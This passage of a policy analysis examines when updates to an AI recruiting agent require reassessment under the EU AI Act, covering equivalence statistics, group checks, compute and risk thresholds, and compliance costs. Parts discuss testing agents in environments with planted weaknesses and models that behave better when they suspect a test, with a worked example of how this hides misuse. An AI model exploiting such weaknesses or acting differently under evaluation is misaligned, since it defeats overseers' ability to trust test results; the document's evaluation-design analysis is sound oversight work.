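
(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

| Cases per model | Measured drop | 95% interval for the true drop | Is the drop within 2 points? |
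|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 points | −0.6 to 6.6 points | The test can't tell |
| 5,000, with the same success rates | 3 points | 1.9 to 4.1 points | Not shown, and performance has definitely dropped |

With 500 cases, the new model could be anywhere from slightly better than the old one to more than 6 points worse, so the test doesn't show whether the drop is within the company's tolerance. With 5,000 cases, the whole interval lies above zero, which shows that performance dropped. The lower end is just under 2 points, so the test doesn't quite show that the drop exceeds the tolerance. But the company is claiming equivalence, which requires the whole interval to lie below 2 points.

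The smaller test's finding of "no statistically significant difference" does not show that the models are equivalent. Any two models pass that kind of check if the test is small enough, so a provider could make a bad swap look harmless by testing less. If the whole interval must instead lie below the tolerance, even good models fail a small test. If both models were right 92% of the time, the company would need about 1,400 cases to pass even if the measured drop were exactly zero, and about 2,900 for an 80% chance of passing.

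#### Comparing the same applications

Because both models scored the same 500 applications, the company can compare their answers case by case and estimate the difference more precisely. Suppose 25 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The drop is still (25 − 10)/500, or 3 points, but the 95% interval narrows to about 0.7 to 5.3 points. The company can now conclude that the new model is worse without collecting more applications. Running each application ten times would also help by averaging out random variation in the model's answers, but it would not be as informative as testing 5,000 separate applications, because the ten runs all concern the same person.

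The number of changed answers matters even when accuracy stays the same. If 20 answers had gone from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, 40 of the 500 applicants would have had a different result. Ferrario and Hatherley discuss "update compatibility", which means restricting an update so that the system's behaviour stays the same where continuity matters. The company could also have a recruiter read every application whose result changed. In the first example, reading those 35 applications would take a day at most, and it may reveal a pattern that can't be seen in the totals.

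Ferrario and Hatherley also suggest sorting performance into levels, so that crossing a boundary triggers a review but small fluctuations within a level don't. In their simplified example, the top level starts at 90% accuracy. The recruiting agent would drop out of that level by falling from 92% to 89%. But with 500 cases, the interval around 89% runs from about 86% to 92%, so the company can't be sure whether the new model is above or below the boundary. Levels simplify the decision once the provider has measured performance precisely enough, but they don't reduce the number of cases needed to measure it.

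#### Checking groups of applicants

A modest overall drop can hide a large one for a particular group. The same totals could have come about like this:

| Applicants | Right with the old model | Right with the new model | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 55 | 46 of 50 (92%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 12 points |
| 55 and under | 414 of 450 (92%) | 405 of 450 (90%) | 2 points |
| All | 460 of 500 (92%) | 445 of 500 (89%) | 3 points |

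Older applicants bear much of the loss. But with only 50 of them in the test, the interval for their drop runs from about −1 to 25 points if the company again treats the results as independent samples. A provider could truthfully report no significant effect on older applicants, even though the test was too small to rule out a large one. With 500 older applicants and the same rates, the interval would be about 8 to 16 points. The company should therefore include enough test cases from each group to judge the effect on that group, even if the group is small among real applicants.

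Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. If the company checks ten groups and nothing has changed, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference by accident, assuming the checks are independent. The usual solution is to require stronger evidence for each group or to repeat the test on new cases. The company should decide which to do before it sees the results.

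The shortlists also need a separate check for unfairness. An answer counts as right if it matches the recruiters' judgement, but the recruiters may have been unfair to older applicants. If they were, a new model that copies their judgement more closely would look more accurate. Comparing the share of each group that reaches the shortlist is a rough check, though a difference can have legitimate reasons.

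#### Testing actions as well as scores

Accuracy tests don't measure what else the agent tries to do, so the company should also compare how many tool calls each model makes, which data it requests and how often the software blocks it. Ordinary applications give an agent few opportunities to misbehave, so the company could copy Anthropic's method and build a test environment with deliberate weaknesses, such as a readable password or a folder that the agent has no reason to open. If the new model exploits these weaknesses more often than the old one, that is a warning, even if the real system has no known weakness of this kind.

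A model may behave differently if it detects a test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2's output included suspicions of being tested more often than that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Real applications look less like a test, so the company can reduce this problem by running the new model on current ones in the background while recruiters see only the old model's results. The applications contain candidates' personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for using them this way.

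### Can an improvement be a substantial modification?

Suppose the results had instead shown that the new model was more accurate overall and for every group, attempted fewer forbidden actions and cost less. The company had not planned the swap. There are serious arguments for calling this a substantial modification, even though it would seem odd to do so.

Part of the case depends on reading "affected" broadly, so that better compliance counts too. CERRE includes changes that make a system meet its requirements "to a different degree", which can mean better or worse. Ferrario and Hatherley's overview of changes under the Act likewise lists updates that cause "materially different" accuracy or robustness. Ferrario's identity test leads to the same result, because a system that rises to a higher level of trustworthiness is no longer at the same level.

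Another of Ferrario's examples shows a limit of that last argument. An airport authority compares two face recognition systems from the same vendor. They are equally accurate, but one is faster, and the vendor wants a higher fee for it as a different product. The authority considers them the same because passengers are queuing anyway. Under Ferrario's test, the answer depends on whether speed is among the requirements that define the system. Faster scoring alone would hardly make the recruiting agent a new system, since the recruiters who use it can wait a few seconds.

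A stronger argument is that "every measure" includes only the measures somebody chose. Anthropic reports that testers found Fable 5.2 communicated more clearly than earlier versions, so the recruiting agent would presumably explain its scores better. Recruiters might then understand the scores better, but they might also accept a wrong score more readily because the explanation sounds convincing. Human oversight could get worse even as accuracy and clarity improved. The company would have to repeat its test with planted errors to find out.

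The case against requiring a reassessment is that it is meant to find systems that may no longer comply, and a provider with good new evidence on every requirement has already shown that its system complies. If the provider must still repeat the formal procedure, it may keep the old model for longer, and that model will continue to wrongly leave some applicants off the shortlist. A change that demonstrably lowers every relevant risk would also fall below the threshold in the Blue Guide and the cybersecurity guidance, as long as the purpose stays the same.

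Much of the disagreement is about whether the provider should judge the change before or after testing it. Before testing, nobody knows whether an unfamiliar model will be better in this agent, so almost any unplanned swap creates a real possibility that the agent will no longer meet a requirement. Thorough, successful tests may remove most of that possibility. Under US device law, the change is generally judged before testing, since successful routine tests do not override a worrying risk assessment.

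Judging beforehand is also the better approach for the AI Act. Otherwise a provider could try the new model, choose tests the model does well on, and cite the results as proof that it needed no new assessment. A provider that fixed its tests and pass marks in the initial assessment cannot do this, and it can argue that a swap that passes them was foreseen. Without such a plan, the company should treat its better model as a substantial modification. It will already have done much of the testing that the new assessment requires.

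The answer can be different for a narrow correction. If the supplier fixes a fault that made the model misread dates in one file format, and the company can confirm that results change only for applications in that format, most of the old evidence still holds. A company can rarely confirm this kind of limit for a new version of a large language model, because further training can change its answers to almost any input.

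## Proposed thresholds for when to reassess

Two careful providers could ask the same questions about a new tool and still disagree about whether adding it requires a new assessment. A regulator could make these decisions more predictable with a general rule. Regulators have adopted only two of the six candidate rules below, and neither was written for agents.

| Reassess the agent if... | Who uses or proposes the rule |
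|---|---|
| the change plan doesn't list the change | Nobody as a complete rule, though it is one condition in the AI Act's definition |
| the change uses more than a set amount of training compute | The European Commission, in non-binding guidelines about models |
| the agent gains a new kind of action, such as paying or sending | Nobody as a complete rule |
| its measured behaviour moves beyond a set margin | Researchers, in proposals about models |
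| the change creates a new or higher risk | EU product law and US device law, in different forms |
| small changes turn out to add up to a large one at a periodic review | CERRE, as a proposal |

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), an article about companies that modify other companies' models, lists four qualities of a good threshold: it tracks risk closely, is easy to measure, is hard to game and does not catch too many harmless cases. These qualities often conflict. A threshold based on the number of employees, one of the article's examples, is easy to measure but tracks risk poorly.

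### Any change outside the change plan

The AI Act's definition of substantial modification exempts planned changes. A regulator could set a stricter threshold and require a new assessment for every unplanned change, whether or not it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

Applying this rule would take little more than a list of planned changes. It would require reassessment for the recruiting agent's social media search, its write access to personnel records and any unplanned model swap. It would also require reassessment for the calendar of public holidays and a corrected spelling mistake in the agent's instructions, unless the provider had listed them.

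The rule would miss planned changes that turn out badly. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that when a provider retrains a model, the change plan describes versions that don't exist yet, and tests of one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) do not describe the next one. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) write that they know of no technique that can limit in advance how far fine-tuning (training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of data) will change the model's behaviour. They doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

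This is a good reason to retest each planned change when it is ready for release. Under the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer should record a modification that fails its planned tests and not put it into use. Applying the same rule to AI agents would fix much of this weakness.

Gaming is harder to prevent. Only unlisted changes would need a new assessment, so providers would have an incentive to write entries as broad as "communication tools". The authority would then have to judge whether each entry was specific enough, which would make the rule much less simple.

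### A training-compute threshold

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) already set a numerical threshold for a related question, which is when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one. The threshold is based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

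According to the European Commission (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). One sign of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The company must then document the modification and summarise the new training data, among other duties, but it does not need a conformity assessment. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

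#### The one-third rule in numbers

For many large language models, the guidelines allow a simple estimate of training compute:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose the recruiting agent runs on a model with 70 billion parameters, and the software company fine-tunes that model on 200,000 past applications of 1,000 tokens each, making three passes through them.

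| Step | Tokens | Compute | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the original model | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 100% |
| The one-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 33% |
| Fine-tuning on past applications | 600 million | 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.004% |
| Adding an email sender | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The company would need about five billion applications to reach the threshold in one pass. If it doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace the threshold with a third of 10²³ FLOP for a model without systemic risk, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with it. The lower substitute applies in this example and is about 1/63 of the real threshold, but the fine-tuning would still use less than 1% of the substitute.

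Connecting the email sender uses no training compute because it doesn't change the model's parameters. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. By that definition, a tool is part of the system. Lowering the training-compute threshold wouldn't help, because connecting the tool would still use no training compute.

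The rule also misses model swaps, since the recruiting company trains nothing when it switches to another supplier's model. The supplier's own updates don't count either, because the Commission considers everything a developer does to its model after the large initial training run part of the same model's lifecycle. Under an earlier draft, developers' changes to their own models could have created new ones, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), but the final threshold applies only to changes made by other companies.

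The one-third rule would be a bad way to decide when to reassess an agent, but none of this makes it a bad way to decide who must document a modified model, which is its purpose. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

#### Cheap changes with large effects

Training compute is a poor guide to how much a change improves a model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* summarises a 2023 study in which Davidson and colleagues looked at ways to improve models after their main training, including tool use, better prompts and scaffolding (software that organises a model's work over several steps). They estimated that getting the same benchmark improvement from more training would have taken more than five times the original compute for most of the methods, and more than twenty times for many.

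Training a model with five times the compute takes an additional four times the original amount, which is twelve times the one-third threshold, yet fine-tuning in the study typically used under 1% of the original training compute. The study used older models, and its tool example involved fine-tuning a model to use a search engine, so the figures don't show how much connecting a tool improves a current model. Benchmark gains also don't measure risk, since a tool for sending email might not improve any benchmark score but could still let an agent send a rejection to the wrong person.

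Fine-tuning that uses little compute can also remove safeguards, and the one-third rule would miss this too. The same article cites research in which ordinary, harmless training data accidentally weakened models' safety behaviour.

#### Ways around the threshold

A company could split one large modification into several small ones, such as four of 10% each instead of one of 40%. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that the guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications count together, and advises companies to keep a running total. Estimates may also be off by up to 30%, so in the example above, a company could report 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, when the true figure was 2.2 × 10²⁴.

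*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a similar problem with compute thresholds in general. A developer can fine-tune an existing model that is below the threshold to make it more capable, instead of training a new model that would exceed it.

The Commission may change its compute thresholds. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of them among the Commission's priorities for the year.

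### A new kind of action

A regulator could instead list kinds of action and require a reassessment whenever an agent gains the ability to take one. The list might include paying money, sending messages outside the company, running code and altering records. This rule would cover many of the tools that a compute threshold misses. It would also be fairly easy to apply, because the provider can see which actions are possible from the software that runs the tools.

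Giving the recruiting agent an email sender or write access to personnel records would require a reassessment before either could do any harm. Letting it run code in a closed environment would also require one, even though that change is probably not substantial under the AI Act.

The rule would not cover tools that only bring in information. The social media search does not send, pay or change anything, but it can lower an applicant's score because of someone else's posts. The rule also would not cover a new language model or an increase from 20 to 200 applications between checks, since neither adds a new kind of action. The same is true of a larger permission of an existing kind, such as raising an agent's limit for refunding applicants' travel costs from €20 to €2,000, so the list would need to include amounts as well.

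Much would depend on how the list defined each kind. A provider could claim that an agent showing messages to recruiters already "communicates". In the first assessment, it could also include one harmless example of every kind of action, such as an email to a test address, so that no later action would count as new.

A more serious way around the rule is to have other software take the action. Suppose the agent writes "reject" next to a candidate's name in a spreadsheet, and an ordinary program emails a rejection to everyone marked that way. The agent has only edited a spreadsheet, but no person has approved the rejection. The rule would therefore have to cover every effect that follows from the agent's output without a human decision in between.

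### What existing instruments require when tools change

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to treating a new tool as a trigger for reassessment. Companies can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's page on the code, so it doesn't cover the recruiting company.

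Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), these providers commit to quick evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses while running) or "affordances". An affordance is something a model's surroundings allow it to do, so a new tool or permission fits the term well.

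However, the code offers these only as examples, joined by "and/or". A developer could choose time and training compute, leave out affordances and still follow the wording. It would have to describe and justify that choice in its safety framework, the document explaining how it manages severe risks.

A quick evaluation can lead to a broader one, or to a full assessment of systemic risk. The developer must also do a full assessment before the model goes on the market and whenever the conditions in Measure 7.6 apply. The developer may reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still fit. This staged approach would suit agents, because a new tool would first trigger a short test, and the full assessment would follow only if the result was worrying.

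Developers' own safety frameworks are less useful as a model for regulators because a company that sets its own threshold for reassessment can also change it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI dated between April and September 2025, including the third version of Google DeepMind's. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, has a separate part on updating reports about models. The template draws mainly on the Code of Practice and secondarily on California's SB 53.

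SB 53, a state law on the most advanced models, requires their developers to publish a report when they release a new or "substantially modified" model. That wording describes the model, so it fits fine-tuning better than adding a tool, which leaves the parameters unchanged. The law requires only disclosure, which is much less demanding than a new conformity assessment.

The European Commission notes that a model's level of autonomy or tool use can be decisive in its decision to designate the model as posing systemic risk. But that designation concerns the duties of the model's developer, and a company that builds an agent on the model would not have to reassess the agent because of it.

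### A measured change in behaviour

Another approach is to measure how much the agent's behavior changes, regardless of what was modified. The provider would run a fixed set of tests before and after each modification and reassess the agent if the results differed by more than a set margin.

Pacchiardi and colleagues, working as external experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, developed a method of this kind for judging when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new one. They compared two ways of measuring the difference between the modified model and the original.

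#### Comparing abilities

One method assigns a model a level in each of four broad abilities and adds up the absolute differences between the old and new levels. If the old levels are 4.0, 5.0, 4.5 and 3.5, and the new ones are 4.2, 5.1, 4.4 and 4.5, the total difference is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.4.

A regulator could use only the largest difference, which here is 1.0, but the total is harder to evade by splitting a modification into smaller ones. If three modifications each raise a different ability by 0.5, the total is 1.5, while the largest difference stays at 0.5. This works only if the regulator compares the latest version with the original, because each version differs from the one before by only 0.5.

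#### Comparing individual answers

The other method checks whether two models give the same answers to the same questions. It uses a score called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models with the same accuracy would show by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two versions of the recruiting agent each make the right decision on 460 of 500 applications but disagree with each other on 40, so they agree on 92%. Two unrelated models that were each right 92% of the time would both be right on 0.92² of the applications and both wrong on 0.08², so they would agree about 85% of the time. In the simple form that uses only final decisions, CAPA is therefore about 0.46, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

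Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare abilities, because the score for individual answers depends heavily on which questions the tester chooses. Comparing abilities makes sense for a model that can do thousands of different tasks. Comparing individual answers seems better for the recruiting agent, because the agent has one main task and each changed answer affects a person.

They treat tools and scaffolding as changes to the system, so their method would not cover the email sender unless a regulator applied it to the whole agent. They leave the choice of threshold to policymakers. As an easier alternative, they consider predicting the change in behaviour from the amount of compute or data used, but conclude that someone would first have to test how well this works for each method of modification. The Commission's one-third rule relies on this kind of prediction.

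*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) proposes a standard report on changes in a model's behaviour. In its sample report, a model recommended urgent care in 29.0% of cases before fine-tuning and in 10.8% afterwards. The report presents this drop as evidence about substantial modification, but notes that Article 3(23) contains no numerical threshold and that the final decision is a legal one. A regulator would have difficulty choosing a single number, because a drop of 18 percentage points could be deadly for urgent-care recommendations but would hardly matter for the use of bullet points.

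#### Problems with tests

A fixed test can detect only the changes its designers thought of. If none of the 500 reference applications has a matching social media profile, adding the social media search won't change any score. If the tests measure only scores, they won't detect the email sender either. A provider can also tune its agent to tests it knows, so an authority would need to keep some of them secret or replace them regularly.

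The tests should also let the agent show what it can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code of Practice requires evaluations that minimise both under-elicitation (failing to bring out a model's real abilities) and deception by the model. The evaluations must also match the model's expected use, and testers may adapt tools and scaffolding, among other things. For the recruiting agent, this means testing with every tool it will have in practice.

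Random variation makes narrow margins unreliable. Suppose 40 of the 500 reference applications are borderline, and the agent has an even chance of getting each one right on any run. Even if nobody changes the agent, its accuracy will differ by more than 1 percentage point between two runs about 22% of the time, and a 1-point margin would trigger a needless reassessment each time. The provider can reduce this variation by averaging many runs, but it could also run the test several times and report only the most convenient result. The rule would have to fix the number of runs in advance and require the provider to report all of them.

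Averaging doesn't help if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misuses a password in 10% of runs when it believes the situation is real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects 90% of the tests, the measured rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If the next version suspects only half of the tests but otherwise behaves the same, its measured rate is 5.5%, almost three times as high. The reverse is more dangerous, because a new version that recognises tests more often looks safer even if its behaviour in real situations hasn't changed.

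### A new or higher risk

Under a risk rule, the provider checks whether each change creates a new risk or increases an existing one. EU product law already works roughly like this, as the Blue Guide and the cybersecurity guidance show. The rule can cover a new tool, a wider permission, a new model or a change in who supervises the agent, and it can exclude additions that don't raise risk, such as a calendar of public holidays.

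A risk rule also removes a reason to choose one technical method over another. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a deployer could steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it hadn't substantially modified the system. That argument could work even if both methods had the same effect, but under a risk rule only the effect would count.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* notes that general criteria may match a law's aims better and need fewer updates than specific ones, but leave companies less sure whether the law covers them. The recruiting company also has an interest in finding that a change adds no risk, and nobody else checks its answer before release. It may describe the change narrowly, or fail to look for harms that would be expensive to fix.

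A safety case, in which a developer argues from evidence that its system is safe enough for a particular use, could make the judgement easier to check. One of the article's suggested criteria is whether the conditions behind that argument still hold after a modification. Suppose the recruiting agent's safety case includes the condition that no message reaches a candidate without a recruiter's approval. Removing the approval step would clearly break that condition, and an outsider could see this without estimating any risk. But the method works only for conditions that somebody wrote down. The social media search would break no condition unless somebody had written that scores depend only on the application and the job profile.

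CERRE would supplement the general test with lists of examples and, where feasible, numerical indicators, as long as these don't favour one technology over another. Lists would help smaller companies in particular, but they would go out of date, and a provider could design a change to resemble a listed exemption.

The table shows how the rules discussed so far would apply to five unplanned changes to the recruiting agent. It assumes that the behaviour tests measure only scores on fixed reference applications.

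| Change | Not in the plan | Training compute | New kind of action | Measured behaviour | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar of public holidays | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Social media search | Yes | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Email sender without approval | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| New language model | Yes | No | No | If scores move enough | Usually |
| Twelve small edits to the instructions, one a month | Yes, every time | No | No | Perhaps not for any one edit | Perhaps not for any one edit |

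### A periodic review of small changes

The monthly edits are a problem because each can look harmless by itself. Suppose every edit changes the result for 5 of the 500 reference applications, or 1%. If the company compares each version only with the previous one, it never sees a difference larger than 1%. After a year, up to 60 applications, or 12%, could have a different result than in the original assessment.

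CERRE suggests that the AI Office could consider a "backstop" that would require providers to check periodically whether a series of small updates, none substantial alone, adds up to a substantial modification. CERRE also advises keeping routine updates below the threshold. If that advice were followed without some check of this kind, an agent could change almost completely over a few years without a new assessment. CERRE adds that the benefit of the backstop should be weighed against the extra work for providers.

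Besides catching edits to the instructions, a review could reveal that memory has gradually changed an agent's scores, that recruiters now approve messages without reading them, or that several tools have become risky in combination. It would also give the provider a set time to look for changes made by others, such as a new data field from a supplier.

The Code of Practice already requires developers that follow its Safety and Security chapter to assess their safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to believe it no longer works. The assessment covers whether their procedures are adequate and whether they have followed them. A company could pass it without comparing its current model with the one it first assessed.

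As with cumulative changes under the FDA's guidance, the review should compare the agent with the assessed baseline, not with last year's version. But a provider could still switch on a risky tool just after one review, use it during the busiest hiring season and remove it before the next review. Testing only the current version would miss this, so reviewers would have to read the configuration logs for the whole period to find it.

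Even an honest yearly review comes too late for a serious change. If the company removed the approval step the day after a review, the agent could send unapproved rejections for almost a year before anyone had to reassess it. The AI Office could instead require a review after a fixed number of changes, which would come sooner for agents that change often. Providers might then bundle changes into one release to keep the count low, making it harder to tell which change had caused a problem.

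## What each threshold would cost in practice

A provider has to pay to check every change against the threshold and to reassess the agent whenever a change crosses it. Nobody yet knows exactly what a reassessment under the AI Act will cost, because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027. The published figures are forecasts, and several come from groups campaigning for lighter rules.

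### What the published figures cover

The newest official estimates are in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied its Digital Omnibus proposal. The Commission values an hour of work in information services at €40. Entering a system in the EU database should take no more than 2.5 hours on average, or €100. Documenting a high-risk system and providing the required information costs about €8,000, or 200 hours at that rate. The €8,000 figure comes from the Commission's impact assessment for the 2021 AI Act proposal, so it predates today's agents.

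Industry figures are much higher. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) warns that a small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system could pay up to €319,000 at first and €150,000 a year afterwards. It attributes the first figure to the same 2021 assessment. It also gives a newer estimate of €600,000, based on about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, over €200,000 for external certification, and 10–20% of management time.

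The newer estimate comes from Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, who interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* gives a minimum of about €200,000 a year for smaller companies, but that figure comes from the same study, so it is not independent confirmation. The German AI Association, an industry group, was one of the study's two publishers.

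The official and industry figures differ so much partly because they cover different work. A company needs compliance staff and management time whether or not it changes its agent, and a reassessment after one change repeats only part of the original assessment.

Costs also depend on technical standards, which were unfinished when the European Commission made its estimates. The Commission used a survey of companies to estimate that compliance would cost 34% more on average without the standards. That average appears to count the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Excluding them would raise the average to about 57%, though the survey had only 44 responses in total.

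#### Notified bodies

There is probably no standard price yet for a notified body's review under the AI Act. The closest available figure, over €200,000 for external certification, presumably covers a company's first certification rather than a single change. Waiting times are just as uncertain. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, lists delays in designating assessment bodies among the main bottlenecks.

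The European Parliament and Council eased this problem for some products. For 18 months from July 2026, notified bodies that already assess products under certain EU laws may also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions. That period ends around January 2028, about six months before the high-risk duties start to apply to those products. If too few bodies have an AI designation by then, a manufacturer such as the maker of the hospital triage assistant may have to wait for an assessment. The recruiting company does its own assessment, so it avoids both the fee and the wait.

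### Assumed prices for the recruiting agent

Comparing the six rules requires a price for each type of work. The prices below are assumptions based on the Commission's figure of €40 an hour.

| Work | Staff time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check against a list or a number | 1 hour | €40 |
| Full risk screening of one change | 6 hours | €240 |
| One run of the fixed tests | 10 hours, plus €200 for the model | €600 |
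| Writing and testing one entry in the change plan | 15 hours | €600 |
| Reassessment after a new tool, permission or instruction | 75 hours | €3,000 |
| Reassessment after a model swap | 300 hours | €12,000 |

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's documentation rules into questions for providers, which give an idea of what screening a change involves. For every relevant change, the provider records the date, the person responsible, the stage in the system's life and the justification, then explains how the change affects compliance and whether it is a substantial modification. CERRE wants official guidance that engineers, product teams and lawyers can all use, which would make the simple cases less work.

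Running the tests costs much less than interpreting them. Scoring 500 applications ten times, at 5,000 tokens each, uses 25 million tokens, which would cost €200 at an assumed price of €8 per million tokens.

A full reassessment takes 300 hours: the Commission's figure of 200 for documentation, plus 100 for testing. A model swap requires all 300 because it casts doubt on almost every old result. For other changes, the company can reuse the results of tests that the change does not affect. The table's figures rest on the assumption that this saves three-quarters of the work.

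### Forty changes in one year

Suppose the company makes 40 changes to the recruiting agent in a year: 18 edits to its instructions, 10 read-only tools, 5 tools that write or send, 3 wider permissions and 4 model swaps. The change plan lists 12 of the edits and 7 of the read-only tools, which leaves 21 unplanned changes.

Suppose also that:

- four of the tools that write or send bring a new kind of action, while the fifth only adds another way of sending messages
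- two model swaps and one edit fail the fixed tests
- three model swaps, two tools and one permission raise risk (the fourth swap only corrects a narrow fault)
- the yearly review finds that small edits have added up to a large change

| Reassess the agent if... | Reassessments | Checks and tests | Cost of checks and tests | Cost of reassessments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the change is not in the plan | 21 | 40 quick checks, 19 plan entries | €13,000 | €99,000 | €112,000 |
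| it uses too much training compute | 0 | 40 quick checks | €1,600 | €0 | €1,600 |
| it brings a new kind of action | 4 | 40 quick checks | €1,600 | €12,000 | €13,600 |
| measured behaviour moves too far | 3 | 40 test runs | €24,000 | €27,000 | €51,000 |
| it raises risk | 6 | 40 risk screenings, 10 test runs | €15,600 | €45,000 | €60,600 |
| a yearly review finds a large total change | 1 | 1 review, including a test run | €4,000 | €12,000 | €16,000 |

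The compute rule is the cheapest because it never requires more than a quick check. Reassessing every unplanned change costs almost twice as much as the risk rule. The behaviour rule triggers half as many reassessments as the risk rule but costs only 16% less, because the company has to run the tests after every change, even a spelling correction.

#### Which assumptions matter most

Reusing old tests saves the most under the strictest rule, which requires reassessment after every unplanned change. If every reassessment cost €12,000, that rule would cost €265,000 in total and the risk rule would cost €87,600. Reuse cuts the first total by 58% but the second by only 31%, because half of the risk rule's reassessments follow model swaps.

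Model swaps account for €36,000 of the risk rule's €60,600. If the company made only one of the three risky swaps, the total would fall to about €36,600. Avoiding one swap saves as much as avoiding four tool reassessments.

The cost also depends on how broadly "affected" is read in the AI Act's definition. On the broadest reading, all 21 unplanned changes might affect compliance, so the company would pay for full risk screening and 21 reassessments. For this one agent, that would cost €114,600 a year, €54,000 more than on the middle reading.

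Using an outside assessor would change the costs even more. If a notified body charged €20,000 per reassessment, the risk rule would cost €180,600 and the first rule €532,000, not counting any delay. A higher hourly rate would raise every total but hardly affect the ranking.

An entry in the change plan costs €600 and avoids a €3,000 reassessment if the company later makes the change. The entry is therefore worth writing if the chance of making the change is more than one in five.

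These costs look large next to the official totals. The European Commission estimates that at most 7,425 companies have high-risk applications to register. If each had one agent like this, the risk rule alone would cost about €450 million a year. The Commission estimates that compliance would cost all providers together €100–500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. Most high-risk systems surely change less often than this agent, but the 2021 estimates do not seem to allow for products that change almost every week.

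### How companies might respond

The totals are for a company that makes the same 40 changes under every rule. But a company that has to pay €12,000 to improve its agent may decide not to.

#### Withheld and bundled updates

Suppose the company finds a correction that would prevent one scoring error in every 1,000 applications. If 40 employers each receive 1,000 applications a month, the correction would help 40 people a month. The company would pay for the reassessment, but most of the benefit would go to applicants, who are not its customers.

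The AI Act only partly prevents this. A provider must correct a system that no longer complies, but it need not improve one that does. A strict threshold therefore discourages improvements to agents that only just comply. Security fixes are the most worrying case, because attackers may exploit a flaw while the provider is preparing its documents. Under the first rule, a sensible provider would list in its change plan any fixes that restore the agent's original behaviour.

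Some companies may keep a product out of the EU. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that Meta declined to release an advanced model there, citing regulatory uncertainty. A clear threshold could reduce that uncertainty, even if it were fairly strict.

A milder response is to bundle changes. If the company released all its unplanned changes in four quarterly packages, each with one model swap, it would need four full reassessments under the first rule, which would cost €48,000 instead of €99,000. Under the risk rule, bundling would save only €9,000, so the company would have less reason to wait.

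When the company bundles new tools, it tests them together and may notice a dangerous combination. But a finished correction would wait six weeks on average, and in the example above, about 60 applicants would get a wrong score in the meantime.

#### Changes designed to stay under the line

*Red Teaming AI Policy* uses the word "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. In one of its examples, the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, and seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that fell outside the definition. An AI company could likewise look for an unregulated way to get the same result.

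One such route is to describe the intended purpose as narrowly as possible. The paper argues that this reduces the provider's testing and makes it easier for a customer to become the provider. The recruiting company could say its agent is only for entry-level shop jobs and then sell it to employers that mostly hire managers. An employer that adapted the agent to its own vacancies might have to pay for the reassessment. An authority could still compare the stated purpose with the company's sales material.

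Another tactic is "benchmark shopping", or choosing the tests that give the most convenient result. The paper discusses it for general-purpose models, but companies could use it just as well to get around the behaviour rule. A company that expected a new model to treat career breaks differently could leave applicants with career breaks out of its reference set.

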